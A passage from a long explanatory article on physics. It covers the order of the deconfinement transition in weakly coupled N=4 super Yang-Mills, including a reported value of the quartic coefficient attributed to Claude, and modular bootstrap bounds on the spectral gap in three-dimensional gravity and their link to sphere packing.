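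These figures are correct only to leading order in b. Aharony and colleagues also solved a simplified matrix model exactly, as a check on the argument. For b = −0.04 its equations put the jump at m² ≈ 0.0115, and u₁ lands at about 0.56. Both differences shrink as b gets smaller. (Readers who consult the 2003 paper will find the temperature of the jump printed as T_H − |b|/2K. The paper's own condition, m² = |b|/4, gives T_H − |b|/4K.)

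### What depended on the sign

If b is negative in N=4 super Yang-Mills, the transition is sudden at both weak and strong coupling, and the simplest assumption is that it is sudden everywhere in between. In that case, the system leaves the low-temperature phase before it reaches the Hagedorn temperature, and long strings therefore never dominate it in equilibrium.

Aharony and colleagues also compared how temperature depends on energy at weak and strong coupling. When b is negative, the weakly coupled theory cools as it gains energy over a range of energies, as a small black hole does. They drew one curve for gauge theories at weak coupling and another for string theory at strong coupling, and the two had the same general form.

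If b had been positive, the transition would have been continuous at weak coupling and sudden at strong coupling, so it would have had to switch from one to the other at some coupling in between, probably around one. Weak coupling would also have had a new stable phase, in which the points are unevenly spread but no gap has opened. Aharony and colleagues speculated that the dual of this phase would be a previously unknown kind of stable black hole.

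Physicists still study this middle phase in other models. *Dominant Young Diagrams in Matrix Models and Partial Deconfinement* (Shimada and Watanabe, 2026) describes it as partly deconfined, meaning that a smaller M × M block of each N × N matrix behaves like plasma while the rest stays confined.

### What the calculation requires

Finding b requires a one-loop calculation for m₂², a two-loop calculation for I and a three-loop calculation for A. The 2003 paper ended with the calculation under way for two theories, pure Yang-Mills and N=4 super Yang-Mills. The same five physicists, including Aharony and Marsano, finished the pure Yang-Mills calculation in 2005. Their paper, *A First Order Deconfinement Transition in Large N Yang-Mills Theory*, gives every step and shows what the N=4 calculation would involve.

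They began by choosing a gauge, a convention that removes redundant parts of the gluon field. Their choice let them eliminate the time component of the field exactly, along with the auxiliary fields that the convention introduces. This left only physical gluon waves, but added some interactions between them. Three two-loop diagrams and fourteen three-loop diagrams remained.

Each diagram then took the same series of steps:

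1. Give every line in the diagram an angular momentum, which on a sphere takes the place of ordinary momentum.
2. For each interaction, integrate the product of the vibration patterns that meet there over the sphere.
3. Integrate over the imaginary times at which the interactions happen.
4. Expand the result in powers of U and keep only the part that multiplies u₁⁴ (or u₁²u₂ for the two-loop diagrams).
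5. Add up the contributions from all the angular momenta.

For thirteen of the fourteen three-loop diagrams, the group could do the last step only numerically.

### Infinities and gauge symmetry

Most of the three-loop sums are infinite. When the angular momentum is cut off at J, they grow like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/J, which increases without bound as J increases. The infinities cancel when all fourteen diagrams are added, but the finite remainder depends on how the sums are cut off.

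The difference between two copies of the sum above is zero if both stop at J = 1,000. If the second stops at J = 2,000 instead, the difference is −0.693, and it stays close to that value however far both sums are extended in the same proportion. A leftover like this could decide the result of a calculation in which only a sign matters. The cut-off, or regulator, must therefore preserve the gauge symmetry of the theory.

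Physicists usually meet this requirement with dimensional regularisation, which means calculating in a number of dimensions slightly different from four. On a three-sphere, this involves adding flat directions to the curved ones. The group could write down the resulting expressions but found them hard to evaluate because they mix sums over angular momentum with integrals over ordinary momentum.

They used a plain limit on angular momentum instead. This limit breaks gauge symmetry, so they added correction terms, called counterterms, to restore it. To find the size of these terms, they considered a simpler problem, the interaction of four gluons at one loop, and required the plain limit to give the same answer as dimensional regularisation. They could do this in flat space because the corrections concern very short distances, at which a sphere looks flat. Both coefficients they needed were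 1/60.

### How close the cancellation was

Seven of the fourteen diagrams had positive finite parts, which added up to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the other seven had negative ones, which added up to about −12.3 × 10⁻⁴. The total was −4.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the counterterms changed it to −4.3 × 10⁻⁴. The largest single contribution was −6.6 × 10⁻⁴, so anyone who left out that diagram would have obtained a positive total and predicted the wrong kind of transition.

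Dividing by the transition temperature, 0.759/R, turns −4.3 × 10⁻⁴ into −5.7 × 10⁻⁴. The link between u₁ and u₂ contributes only another −0.02 × 10⁻⁴. The quartic coefficient for pure Yang-Mills theory on a three-sphere is therefore

b ≈ −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ²,

and the transition is sudden. The group put the numerical error in the three-loop sum at less than 0.3 × 10⁻⁴, far too small to affect the sign.

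At λ = 0.1, b is −5.7 × 10⁻⁶, much smaller in magnitude than the −0.04 in the worked example. The barrier's height, N²|b|/64, is then 0.0009 for N = 100. The height reaches one at about N = 3,350, and for smaller N the jump is smeared out.

Because so much depended on the unusual regulator, the group tested it further by repeating five of the three-loop diagrams with a different kind of cut-off. In 2006 three of the group, Aharony, Marsano and Van Raamsdonk, published a related calculation, *Two Loop Partition Function for Large N Pure Yang-Mills Theory*. They calculated how interactions shift the Hagedorn temperature of the gluon theory and got the same answer by an independent method. This supports the way they handled the theory on a sphere, but only up to two loops.

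### Why nobody could guess the answer

A second result showed that the first could not be assumed to hold for other theories. Also in 2006, Papadodimas, Shieh and Van Raamsdonk studied gluons on a two-sphere, the surface of an ordinary ball, in *A second order deconfinement transition for large N 2+1 dimensional Yang-Mills theory*. The theory has the same kind of particle and the same set of diagrams, but one fewer dimension of space. This time b was positive, so the transition is continuous, and a third-order transition follows at a slightly higher temperature.

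So removing one dimension was enough to reverse the sign. The transition on the two-sphere also probably changes character between weak and strong coupling. On a large two-sphere the gluon theory is strongly coupled, so physicists rely on computer simulations, which suggest a continuous transition for two or three colours, a weak jump for five and a stronger one for six. If the trend continues to large N, Papadodimas and colleagues argue, the transition must switch from continuous to sudden at some radius of the sphere. A positive b would have implied a similar change between weak and strong coupling in N=4 super Yang-Mills.

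The shape of the space can also matter. *Phases of a two dimensional large N gauge theory on a torus* (2011) covers gluons on a small torus, a space where each direction closes up like a circle. There are two continuous transitions when all the directions are small, as on the two-sphere, but a single sudden one when one direction is large. Agreement between the three-sphere result and the Hawking-Page transition was therefore weak evidence about N=4 super Yang-Mills, even though both concern a three-sphere.

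A more direct reason to doubt the comparison is that the pure Yang-Mills calculation leaves out the scalars and fermions, which supply nearly all of z in the N=4 theory.

### What physicists did finish for N=4

The Hagedorn temperature proved easier than b. In 2004 Spradlin and Volovich, in *A Pendant for Pólya*, worked out its first correction by returning to Sundborg's necklaces. Interactions change the energy of each necklace, and to first order in λ the change comes only from pairs of neighbouring beads. Spradlin and Volovich therefore counted necklaces with a "pendant", a mark on two neighbouring beads that represents the change in energy. They found

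T_H = 0.380/R × (1 + λ/8π²).

At λ = 0.1 this is an increase of 0.13 per cent, in the same direction as the growth at strong coupling. A 2005 follow-up paper, *More Pendants for Polya*, went one order further, but only for a sector with two kinds of bead.

None of this determines b. As Aharony and colleagues had pointed out, interactions have two effects. They shift the energies of necklaces with far fewer than N beads, which moves the Hagedorn temperature. They also change how the number of states grows at energies of order N², where the necklaces are too long to be told apart as separate objects. The second effect determines b. Spradlin and Volovich's method works only below the Hagedorn temperature and sums over U along with everything else, so it contains no potential for u₁ to examine.

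Mussel and Yacoby (2009) came closer in *The 2-loop partition function of large N gauge theories with adjoint matter*, which extended the two-loop calculation to theories with any number of scalars and fermions and a wide range of interactions between them. They called this a necessary step towards finding the order of the transition, but noted that finding the order would still take a three-loop calculation. In the gluon theory, the two-loop part had changed b by only 0.3 per cent.

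### Why N=4 is harder than gluons alone

The main difficulty is the variety of particles. In the gluon theory, a two-loop diagram in which three lines join the same two points has gluons on all three lines. In N=4 super Yang-Mills, the lines can be three gluons, a gluon and two scalars, a gluon and two fermions, or a scalar and two fermions, so one diagram becomes four. Some three-loop diagrams have six lines, and the choices multiply at every point where lines meet. N=4 super Yang-Mills also adds interactions in which four scalars, or two scalars and two gluons, meet at one point. Elia estimates that the whole calculation has thousands of terms.

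Fermions have their own vibration patterns on the sphere, so they require a further set of integrals. The theory's supersymmetry, which relates fermions to the other particles, makes many contributions cancel at zero temperature. At any higher temperature the cancellations are incomplete, because a fermion field changes sign when it goes once round the circle of imaginary time, while a scalar or gluon field does not.

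The infinities will probably also be more troublesome, though this is an inference from how the 2005 argument works. In the gluon theory, gauge symmetry alone guarantees that they cancel, because it forbids the only kind of counterterm that could absorb them. Scalars allow a similar counterterm that gauge symmetry does not forbid. In N=4 super Yang-Mills, supersymmetry rules out this term, so a regulator that breaks supersymmetry could leave a false contribution to b.

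### Why the problem stayed open

In 2003 the five physicists expected to report b for N=4 soon. The following year Spradlin and Volovich described the three-loop work as in progress. The gluon result appeared in 2005, but no value of b for N=4 appeared until the November 2026 preprint that EconoTimes describes, more than 23 years after the problem was set.

The published reasons for the delay are all practical. Aharony and colleagues called the higher-order terms "straightforward in principle but tedious in practice". Two years later they described the trouble with dimensional regularisation on a sphere. According to the 2011 torus paper, the two-sphere and three-sphere were the only curved spaces physicists had studied at weak coupling, because the analysis was difficult. In 2026 Elia attributed the delay to the number of terms and the need to control the infinities.

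Nobody reported that the calculation needed a new idea. The 2005 paper had shown that the method works from start to finish, and Mussel and Yacoby had supplied the two-loop part with scalars and fermions. The remaining work was long and unusually risky. Its goal was to find the sign of b, and because the contributions were likely to cancel heavily, a mistake in any one of them could reverse the answer. This plausibly put people off, especially since most of the effort would go into checking and a negative b would only confirm what the strong-coupling results already suggested.

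Another likely reason is that the most powerful methods developed in the following years did not apply to b. Physicists found that N=4 super Yang-Mills at infinite N has a hidden structure, called integrability, that lets them calculate some quantities, including the Hagedorn temperature, at any coupling. But these methods deal with separate necklaces, and b depends on energies at which the necklaces merge. The three-loop diagrams were still the only known way to calculate b.

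## Claude's result on the Hawking-Page transition

Claude found that b is negative in N=4 super Yang-Mills. At weak coupling the deconfinement transition is therefore first order, like the transition that Hawking and Page found in the gravitational description. EconoTimes reports the preprint's value as

b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ².

This is about 2.6 times the size of the value for gluons alone, −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ², and has the same sign. The signs could have differed, because the gluon calculation leaves out the scalars and fermions. Elia estimates that the N=4 calculation has thousands of terms.

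The figures below combine this value with the formulas from 2003. They hold only if the preprint defines b and λ as the earlier papers did, and only to leading order in λ.

### The size of the effect

The jump itself is not small. However weak the coupling, u₁ goes from 0 to about 1/2 and the energy rises by about 0.375N²/R, the same values as in the free theory. The interactions add the barrier between the two states. Its height is N²|b|/64, which works out as

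barrier = (Nλ/208)².

For λ = 0.1 and N = 100, the barrier height is 0.0023, so the system is almost as likely to be at the top of the barrier as on either side. For N = 10,000, the height is about 23, and the system is ten billion times less likely to be at the top than on either side.

Interactions also affect the transition temperature in two ways. They raise the Hagedorn temperature T_H by a factor of 1 + λ/8π² to first order, and a negative b puts the transition slightly below T_H. The gap between the two temperatures is |b|/4K, where K ≈ 10.4R is the rate at which m² changes with temperature. Further corrections to T_H shift both temperatures together, so they don't change the gap at this order.

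| λ | b | Rise in T_H (parts per million) | Gap between the transition and T_H (parts per million) | N at which the barrier reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 127 | 0.0094 | 20,800 |
| 0.1 | −1.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,270 | 0.94 | 2,080 |
| 1 | −1.48 × 10⁻³ | 12,700 | 94 | 208 |

The last row is at the limit of where a weak-coupling formula applies. At λ = 0.1, the transition temperature rises from 0.3797/R to 0.3801/R, and almost all of the increase comes from the shift in T_H.

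### The same three states at both ends

A negative b also gives the weakly coupled theory a counterpart of the small black hole. Just below T_H, the effective action has a minimum at u₁ = 0, another near u₁ = 1/2, and a peak between them at

u₁² = m²/(2|b|).

The peak is an unstable state with an energy of about 1.5N²u₁²/R. As the temperature rises, m² falls, so the peak moves towards u₁ = 0 and its energy drops. The small black hole behaves the same way.

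The peak exists only while m² lies between 0 and |b|/2. At lower temperatures, where m² is larger, the action rises all the way from u₁ = 0 and only the cold state remains. The hot state therefore has a minimum temperature, as black holes in AdS space do. At T_H the peak reaches u₁ = 0 and the cold state stops being stable.

| | Weak coupling (λ = 0.1) | Strong coupling (λ = 100 million) |
|---|---|---|
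| Lowest temperature of the hot state | 1.9 parts per million below T_H | 0.450/L |
| Transition | 0.94 parts per million below T_H | 0.477/L |
| Highest temperature of the cold state (T_H) | 0.380/R | about 11/L |
| Energy of the unstable state at the transition | 0.19N²/R | 0.23N²/L |
| Energy of the hot state at the transition | 0.375N²/R | 1.5N²/L |
| Barrier | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ N² | 0.098N² |

Both descriptions therefore have a sudden transition, with a cold state, a hot state and an unstable state between them, and the three temperatures come in the same order in each. If b had been positive, the weakly coupled theory would have had no unstable state near the transition.

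### What this means for black holes

At λ = 0.1, a string is 1.8 times as long as the AdS radius. There is no smooth space in which to define a horizon, and the formula that compares the volumes of two spacetimes does not apply. The weak-coupling calculation uses neither a volume nor a horizon but still produces a jump, so the jump does not depend on Einstein's equations being a good approximation.

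网易's *Claude交出两篇黑洞物理学论文，突破数十年未解难题* (2026), a Chinese-language article, concludes that the formation of black holes is built into the underlying quantum theory and is not just a feature of relativity. This is a fair description of N=4 super Yang-Mills if the duality holds at weak coupling, but it is not a general rule about quantum theories. Gluons on a two-sphere obey the same quantum mechanics, and their transition is continuous at weak coupling. Gluons on a three-sphere do have a first-order transition, but nobody knows of a smooth spacetime with black holes that is dual to them, so a first-order transition is not enough to identify a black hole.

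Another Chinese article, 网易's *Fable 5.2登场* (2026), describes the weakly coupled case as a very small universe that only quantum theory can describe. The geometry fails there because the universe is small compared with a string. It is still large compared with the Planck length, the size at which quantum fluctuations of gravity become strong. In five dimensions the Planck length is the cube root of G, so G = πL³/(2N²) gives an AdS radius L of about 400 Planck lengths for N = 10,000. At λ = 0.1, the same radius is only 0.56 string lengths.

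Claude's result applies in the limit where N goes to infinity. In that limit, the radius grows without bound in Planck lengths but stays fixed in string lengths. The result shows that the transition is still sudden when strings are too long for ordinary geometry to make sense. It does not cover strong quantum fluctuations of spacetime, which appear at small N, where the transition is not sharp anyway.

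Elia writes that the result strengthens the holographic duality in two extreme regimes. The support is mild, because the duality did not predict the sign of b at weak coupling. A positive b would also have been compatible with the duality if the transition changed character at an intermediate coupling. A conflict would require two calculations of the same quantity at the same coupling to disagree, and here the couplings are far apart.

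### The phase diagram

The two results fix both ends of the transition line on a plot of temperature against the coupling λ. In units where R = L, the line starts at 0.380/R for λ = 0, rises at first, and approaches 0.477/R at very large λ. The gas is below the line, and the plasma or the large black hole is above it.

The Hagedorn temperature forms a second line, which meets the transition line at λ = 0. At weak coupling, the gap between them is proportional to λ². At strong coupling, the Hagedorn temperature grows as λ^(1/4), while the transition line levels off. Between the two lines, the gas can persist for a while, but it is not the preferred state.

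In the alternative that Aharony and colleagues considered in 2003, b is positive, and the left-hand side of the diagram would show the two continuous transitions as separate lines leaving the starting point, one at the Hagedorn temperature and the other b/2K above it. The extra stable phase would lie between them. If b had been +1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², the lines would have been 1.9 parts per million apart at λ = 0.1.

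There is only one transition at strong coupling, so the wedge would have had to close somewhere. In the simplest version, the wedge closes and the first-order line begins where b falls to zero. Claude's value rules out this wedge at the weak-coupling end.

### Couplings in between

The calculation shows that the simplest possibility is a single line of first-order transitions from weak to strong coupling, but it does not determine what happens at couplings around one or ten.

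Part of the argument is that the line between the two phases of the gauge theory cannot end, because the phases have different symmetries. The boundary between liquid water and steam can end at a critical point because liquid and steam have the same symmetry. In the gauge theory, rotating all N points by the same angle leaves the cold phase unchanged, because its points are evenly spread, but changes the hot phase, whose points are bunched on one side. At infinite N a state either has this symmetry or lacks it, so some boundary must separate the two phases at every coupling.

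The transition could still change from sudden to continuous somewhere along the boundary. Since it is sudden at both ends, if it becomes continuous at one coupling, it has to become sudden again at a larger one. A negative b doesn't require any such change, whereas a positive b would have required at least one.

The known values do not suggest that the transition becomes continuous anywhere between weak and strong coupling. The jump in energy is four times larger at strong coupling than at weak coupling, and the barrier grows from almost nothing to 0.098N². For the transition to become continuous, the barrier would have to shrink to zero and then grow back. Values at the two end points cannot rule out such a dip, however, and a similar change probably occurs in the gluon theory on a two-sphere, where the transition goes from continuous to sudden as the sphere grows.

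There are several ways in which the line could break:

- **The sign of b could change.** The known value is only the first term of a series, and the next is proportional to λ³ and needs four-loop diagrams. If its coefficient were +3 × 10⁻⁴, for example, the two terms would cancel at λ ≈ 5. If it were negative, it would make the barrier higher.
- **Other terms could matter.** At weak coupling the term in u₁⁶ is much smaller than the one in u₁⁴, so the sign of b decides the matter. At moderate coupling it may not be. Suppose b is +0.01 and the coefficient of u₁⁶ is −0.06. The action at u₁ = 1/2 then falls to zero at m² = 0.00125, before m² itself reaches zero, so the transition is sudden even though b is positive.
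- **The averages u₂, u₃ and so on could become active.** At weak coupling they stay close to zero unless u₁ pushes them. If one of them became unstable before u₁ did, the cold phase could give way to a different arrangement of the points.

A further transition could occur inside the hot phase, separating a plasma at weaker coupling from a black hole at stronger coupling. The diagram would then have another line even if the deconfinement transition were sudden at every coupling. Nothing known at either end of the diagram rules this out.

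Comparing the transition temperature with the Hagedorn temperature, T_H, is one way to test for a break in the line. The cold phase cannot exist above T_H, so the transition must happen at or below it. A sudden transition normally happens below T_H, but a continuous one in which u₁ grows from zero happens exactly at T_H. For the line to break in this way, the transition temperature would have to rise to T_H.

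That is hard to imagine at strong coupling, because at λ = 10,000 the Hagedorn temperature T_H is about 1.3/L with the first correction to the flat-space formula, more than twice the transition temperature. The two temperatures are close only at weak and moderate coupling, so a break is most plausible there. Theorists can already calculate T_H at any coupling. If they also found that the transition temperature at moderate couplings was clearly below T_H, that would show the transition there is still sudden.

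## How the modular bootstrap tests theories of quantum gravity

Claude's second result is about gravity in three spacetime dimensions. Gravity is much simpler there than in four or five dimensions but still has black holes, so theorists can ask exact questions about it that are too hard in higher dimensions.

### Gravity in three dimensions

In four dimensions, twenty numbers describe the curvature of spacetime at a point, and Einstein's equations determine ten of them from the matter there. The other ten can be nonzero in empty space, which makes gravitational waves possible. In three dimensions, curvature takes only six numbers, and Einstein's equations determine all of them. Empty space with a negative cosmological constant therefore has the same curvature everywhere, and gravitational waves cannot exist there.

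The theory still allows black holes, which *Three Dimensional Pure Gravity and Generalized Hecke Operators* (2020) gives as the reason it is an interesting model for gravity in higher dimensions. Máximo Bañados, Claudio Teitelboim and Jorge Zanelli discovered these black holes, known as BTZ black holes, in 1992. A small region outside one is identical to a small region of empty AdS space. The two spacetimes differ only in how they close up on themselves.

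For a BTZ black hole of mass M that doesn't rotate, the function that sets the rate of clocks is

f(r) = r²/L² − 8GM.

The function f(r) is zero at the horizon, r₊ = L√(8GM), so M can have any value from zero upwards. Empty AdS space has f(r) = 1 + r²/L², which is the same formula with M = −1/(8G). The lightest black hole therefore has 1/(8G) more energy than empty space. In five dimensions there is no such minimum, and a black hole can be arbitrarily light until quantum effects matter.

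An object with less than the minimum energy of a black hole, 1/(8G), turns the space around it into a cone. At three quarters of that minimum, for example, f(r) = r²/L² + 1/4, and a full turn around the object is only 180°. The angle shrinks to zero as the energy approaches the minimum, and above the minimum there is a horizon.

### Central charge, primary operators and the gap

The boundary of this spacetime has one dimension of space, a circle, and one of time. In 1986, before anyone had proposed holographic duality, David Brown and Marc Henneaux found that gravity in three-dimensional AdS space has infinitely many symmetries at its boundary. These symmetries form two copies of the Virasoro algebra, which every two-dimensional CFT also has. *Advanced Lectures on General Relativity* (2018) concludes that quantum gravity with these boundary conditions, if it exists, is a two-dimensional CFT.

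Brown and Henneaux also found the central charge of this CFT:

c = 3L/(2G).

The central charge, written c from here on (not to be confused with the speed of light), measures how many degrees of freedom a CFT has. A single free field without spin has c = 1, and ten of them have c = 10. A large c means weak gravity, because the AdS radius is then much larger than the Planck length. In three dimensions G is itself the Planck length, so a theory with c = 1,800 has an AdS radius of 1,200 Planck lengths.

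In a CFT each state on the circle corresponds to an operator, a quantity that one could measure at a point. The operator's scaling dimension, Δ, determines how quickly its correlations fade with distance. They fall as 1/r^(2Δ), so with Δ = 1 they drop to a quarter when the distance doubles. The same number gives the state's energy:

E = (Δ − c/12)/L.

The vacuum, the state of lowest energy, has Δ = 0. Its energy is −c/(12L), which equals −1/(8G), the value for empty AdS space.

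The Virasoro symmetries group the states into families. In *A Universal Inequality for CFT and Quantum Gravity*, Hellerman (2009) explains that the lowest state in a family corresponds to an object at rest in the gravity theory. The other states correspond to the same object in motion, or with ripples of the metric added at the boundary, or both. The operator for the lowest state is a primary operator. The spectral gap, Δ₁, is the scaling dimension of the lightest primary above the vacuum.

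The lightest BTZ black hole has M = 0, so its scaling dimension is c/12. If a theory contained only gravity, its only primaries above the vacuum would be black holes, so its gap would have to be about c/12, though quantum effects can shift the mass of the lightest black hole slightly. For c = 1,800, there would be no primary between Δ = 0 and Δ ≈ 150.

Nobody knows whether such a theory of pure gravity exists. In 2007 Witten suggested a series of candidates in *Three-Dimensional Gravity Reconsidered*. The first is a known CFT with an enormous symmetry group called the monster. But when he and Alexander Maloney added up the contributions of the known spacetimes, the total could not be the partition function of any ordinary quantum theory. The known consistent theories of gravity come from string theory, and they contain many objects lighter than a black hole. A proof that every two-dimensional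 CFT has a gap clearly below c/12 would rule out pure gravity.

### Modular invariance

The modular bootstrap looks for such a limit by using one property of the partition function. At temperature T, the CFT has two circles. Space is a circle of length 2πL, and imaginary time is a circle of length 1/T. Together they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A CFT has no preferred length, so only the ratio of the two circles matters:

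β = 1/(2πLT).

In imaginary time, the time direction behaves just like a direction of space. Nothing in the torus itself marks one circle as time, and exchanging the two labels cannot change the partition function. The exchange turns β into 1/β, so

Z(β) = Z(1/β).

This is modular invariance. It means that the theory's behaviour at high temperature follows completely from its behaviour at low temperature. A torus can also have a twist, and the full set of conditions includes twisted ones, which depend on the spins of the states. The simplest version of the bootstrap leaves out the twist and so ignores spin. Only the scaling dimensions matter:

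Z(β) = sum over all states of e^(−2πβ(Δ − c/12)).

In gravity, the exchange relates a spacetime with a black hole to one without. As in five dimensions, the circle of time shrinks to a point only if there is a black hole. The circle of space shrinks to a point only if there is none. The two spacetimes are the same solid doughnut with the labels "time" and "space" exchanged. At β = 1, neither the gas nor the black hole is thermodynamically favored, so the Hawking-Page transition in three dimensions occurs there, at T = 1/(2πL), or about 0.159/L.

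One known theory with c = 4 shows how strict the condition is. Its partition function is exactly 66 at β = 2, where the temperature is low. The vacuum alone contributes e^(4π/3), or about 65.94. At β = 1/2 the total must again be 66, but the vacuum contributes only e^(π/3), or about 2.85, so the other states must supply the remaining 63.15. A proposed list of states fails if it has too few states, too many, or states with the wrong energies. The equation must also hold at every other value of β.

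### A worked bound

With enough symmetry, one can derive a limit on the gap by hand. Suppose the theory has U(1)^c symmetry, which means that waves moving clockwise round the circle carry c conserved charges and waves moving anticlockwise carry c more. A theory of c free fields has this symmetry. The families of states are larger than with Virasoro symmetry alone, and each contains a primary and every possible set of waves on top of it.

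The waves contribute the same factor to every family. Dividing it out leaves a sum over primaries only:

g(β) = β^(c/2) × sum over primaries of e^(−2πβΔ).

The power of β makes up for the way the missing factor changes under the exchange, so that g(β) = g(1/β).

Now let β = e^s. Exchanging the circles changes s to −s, so g is symmetric about s = 0. The slope of a symmetric function is zero at its centre, as are its third derivative and all the other odd ones. With a = c/2 and x = 2πΔ, each primary contributes e^(as − xe^s) to g, and the first and third derivatives at s = 0 give two conditions:

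- **First derivative:** the sum of (a − x)e^(−x) over all primaries is zero.
- **Third derivative:** the sum of [(a − x)³ − 3x(a − x) − x]e^(−x) over all primaries is zero.

The vacuum has x = 0, so it contributes a to the first sum and a³ to the second. Multiplying the first condition by a² and subtracting the second removes the vacuum. What remains is a condition on all the other primaries:

sum of x × [x² − 3(a + 1)x + (a + 1)(2a + 1)] × e^(−x) = 0.

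A theory cannot have a negative number of primaries, and x and e^(−x) are positive. The sum can therefore be zero only if the quadratic in square brackets is negative or zero for at least one primary. It is positive for every x above its larger root, so at least one primary must lie at or below that root. Dividing the root by 2π gives

Δ₁ ≤ [3(a + 1) + √((a + 1)(a + 5))]/(4π).

For c = 4, a is 2 and the quadratic is x² − 9x + 15. Its roots are 2.21 and 6.79, which correspond to Δ = 0.35 and Δ = 1.081. Every theory with this symmetry and c = 4 must have a primary in that range. For c = 12, the upper limit on Δ is 2.37.

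The theory from the previous example meets the condition. Its primaries have whole-number scaling dimensions, and their contributions to the sum are as follows:

| Δ | Number of primaries | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | −5.830 |
| 2 | 2,160 | +5.662 |
| 3 | 6,720 | +0.166 |
| 4 and above | infinitely many | +0.002 |

The negative contribution from the 240 primaries at Δ = 1 cancels all the other contributions, which are positive. If those primaries were at Δ = 1.1 instead, every contribution would be positive and the total could not be zero.

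The fifth, seventh and higher odd derivatives give more conditions, and a better combination of them gives a lower limit. As the number of conditions grows, the limit for c = 4 approaches 1 and the limit for c = 12 approaches 2. The limit for c = 4 can't go below 1 because a theory with that gap exists.

The best possible combination also gives the scaling dimensions of the primaries. It is zero for the vacuum and never negative at or above the gap, so for the total to be zero, it must be exactly zero at the scaling dimension of every primary. In *Fast Conformal Bootstrap and Constraints on 3d Gravity*, Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini (2019) used this to work out a whole spectrum for c = 12, this time with only Virasoro symmetry. With 2,000 conditions, they found a limit within 10⁻³⁰ of 2. They calculated the number of primaries at Δ = 2 as 196,882, to within about 10⁻²⁴, although the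 method doesn't require whole numbers.

### The link to sphere packing

Mathematicians already knew the limits of 1 and 2 from the problem of packing equal spheres as densely as possible. *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli, 2019) showed that the spinless bootstrap with U(1)^c symmetry is closely related to sphere packing in 2c dimensions.

To see the connection, take a lattice, a regular array of points, with one point per unit volume in d dimensions. Add up this quantity for all the points, where r is a point's distance from the origin:

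β^(d/4) × e^(−πβr²).

Every lattice has a dual, made up of the waves that repeat in step with it. If the dual has the same shape as the lattice, the sum is unchanged when β becomes 1/β. The sum then matches g(β) for a CFT, with d = 2c and Δ = r²/2. The vacuum corresponds to the point at the origin, and the gap to the distance between nearest neighbours. Equal spheres centred on the points touch when their radius is half that distance, so a limit on the gap also limits how much of space the spheres can fill.

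In eight dimensions, a gap of 1 means that nearest neighbours are √2 apart, so the spheres have a radius of 0.707 and fill 25.4 per cent of space. The lattice with this gap is E8, in which each sphere touches 240 others, the 240 listed at Δ = 1 in the table above. The two conditions in the worked example imply that no lattice of this kind can fill more than 34.6 per cent. In 24 dimensions, a gap of 2 corresponds to the Leech lattice, whose spheres have a radius of 1 and fill 0.193 per cent of space.

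| c | Dimension of the packing | Limit from two conditions | Best possible limit | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.502 | 0.5 | equal intervals on a line |
| 1 | 2 | 0.587 | 0.577 (conjectured) | hexagonal |
| 4 | 8 | 1.081 | 1 | E8 |
| 12 | 24 | 2.369 | 2 | Leech |

These four cases seem exceptional. In *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (2020), Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues found numerically that no packing reaches the limit for any other c below 90.

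Most sphere packings are not self-dual lattices, and many aren't lattices at all. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had already found a way to put an upper bound on the density of any packing by choosing the best function from a certain class. Hartman and colleagues showed that half of this task is the same as the U(1)^c bootstrap. The other half is to find a second function to go with the first. Nobody has proved that such a function always exists, but one does in every case anyone has checked.

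Cohn and Elkies conjectured that "magic functions" would prove that E8 and the Leech lattice are the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. Computer calculations approximated these functions extremely closely, but nobody could write one down until 2016, when Maryna Viazovska found the function for E8. She and four colleagues soon found the one for the Leech lattice. Also in 2016, Mazáč, working separately, solved a bootstrap problem about four operators on a line. Three years later, he, Hartman and Rastelli applied his solution to the torus and it reproduced the magic functions.

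The bootstrap limit does not always correspond to a real theory. Thaler (2026), in *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap*, describes modular invariance as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a CFT to exist. Chu and Jung (2026), in *Maximizing the spectral gap for free bosonic CFTs*, confirm that a free-field theory has the E8 spectrum at c = 4, but prove that none has the Leech spectrum at c = 12. The spinless sum for the Leech lattice passes every test, but no assignment of spins to the lattice points gives a consistent free-field theory.

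### Limits at large central charge

The important case for gravity is large c, where the dual spacetime is much larger than the Planck length. As c grows, the bound on the gap becomes roughly proportional to c, and the question is how the constant of proportionality compares with 1/12. The worked bound approaches c/(2π), or about c/6.3.

That number cannot be applied directly to pure gravity because it was derived for theories with U(1)^c symmetry, whose duals would have 2c force fields besides gravity. The word "primary" also has a different meaning in the two cases. If the states of a theory with U(1)^c symmetry are sorted by Virasoro symmetry alone, there are always primaries at Δ = 1, however large c is. Pure gravity requires a bound that assumes only Virasoro symmetry.

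Hellerman proved the first bound of this kind in 2009, with the same two derivatives as in the worked example. He assumed that c is greater than 1, that the theory has no symmetry of this type beyond Virasoro, and that its scaling dimensions are separate values and not a continuous range. He found

Δ₁ < c/6 + 0.474.

In gravitational terms, every theory must contain an object with a mass of at most about 1/(4G), twice the mass of the lightest black hole. His paper left open whether a better argument could lower the limit, possibly by a factor of two.

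Hartman and colleagues improved on that limit in 2019 without a computer search. A torus can be folded onto a sphere so that it covers the sphere twice, except at four points. This turns the partition function into a correlation between four operators, and Mazáč had solved a very similar problem exactly. His solution gives Δ₁ < (c + 4)/8 for every c above 12, with either symmetry. At c = 4 and c = 12, the same formula gives limits of 1 and 2, which are the best possible. For large c, Hartman and colleagues refined the argument and lowered the Virasoro limit to c/8.503.

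Numerical work went further, but a larger c requires more derivatives before the limit converges, and standard methods could not go much beyond c = 150. Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini used the pattern of zeros in the best combination. If the combination is zero at every primary, one can solve for the scaling dimensions directly instead of searching through all possible combinations. The equations are hard to solve without a good first guess, but the solution for a small number of conditions provides one for a larger number. A calculation took a few hours on a laptop, while they estimated that the standard method would have needed at least ten million hours of processor time.

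They reached c = 1,800 and found that the limit there is at most c/8.956. To estimate the limit for infinite c, they fitted a curve to their results between c = 300 and c = 700:

Δ₁ ≈ c/9.08 + 0.439 ln c − 0.896.

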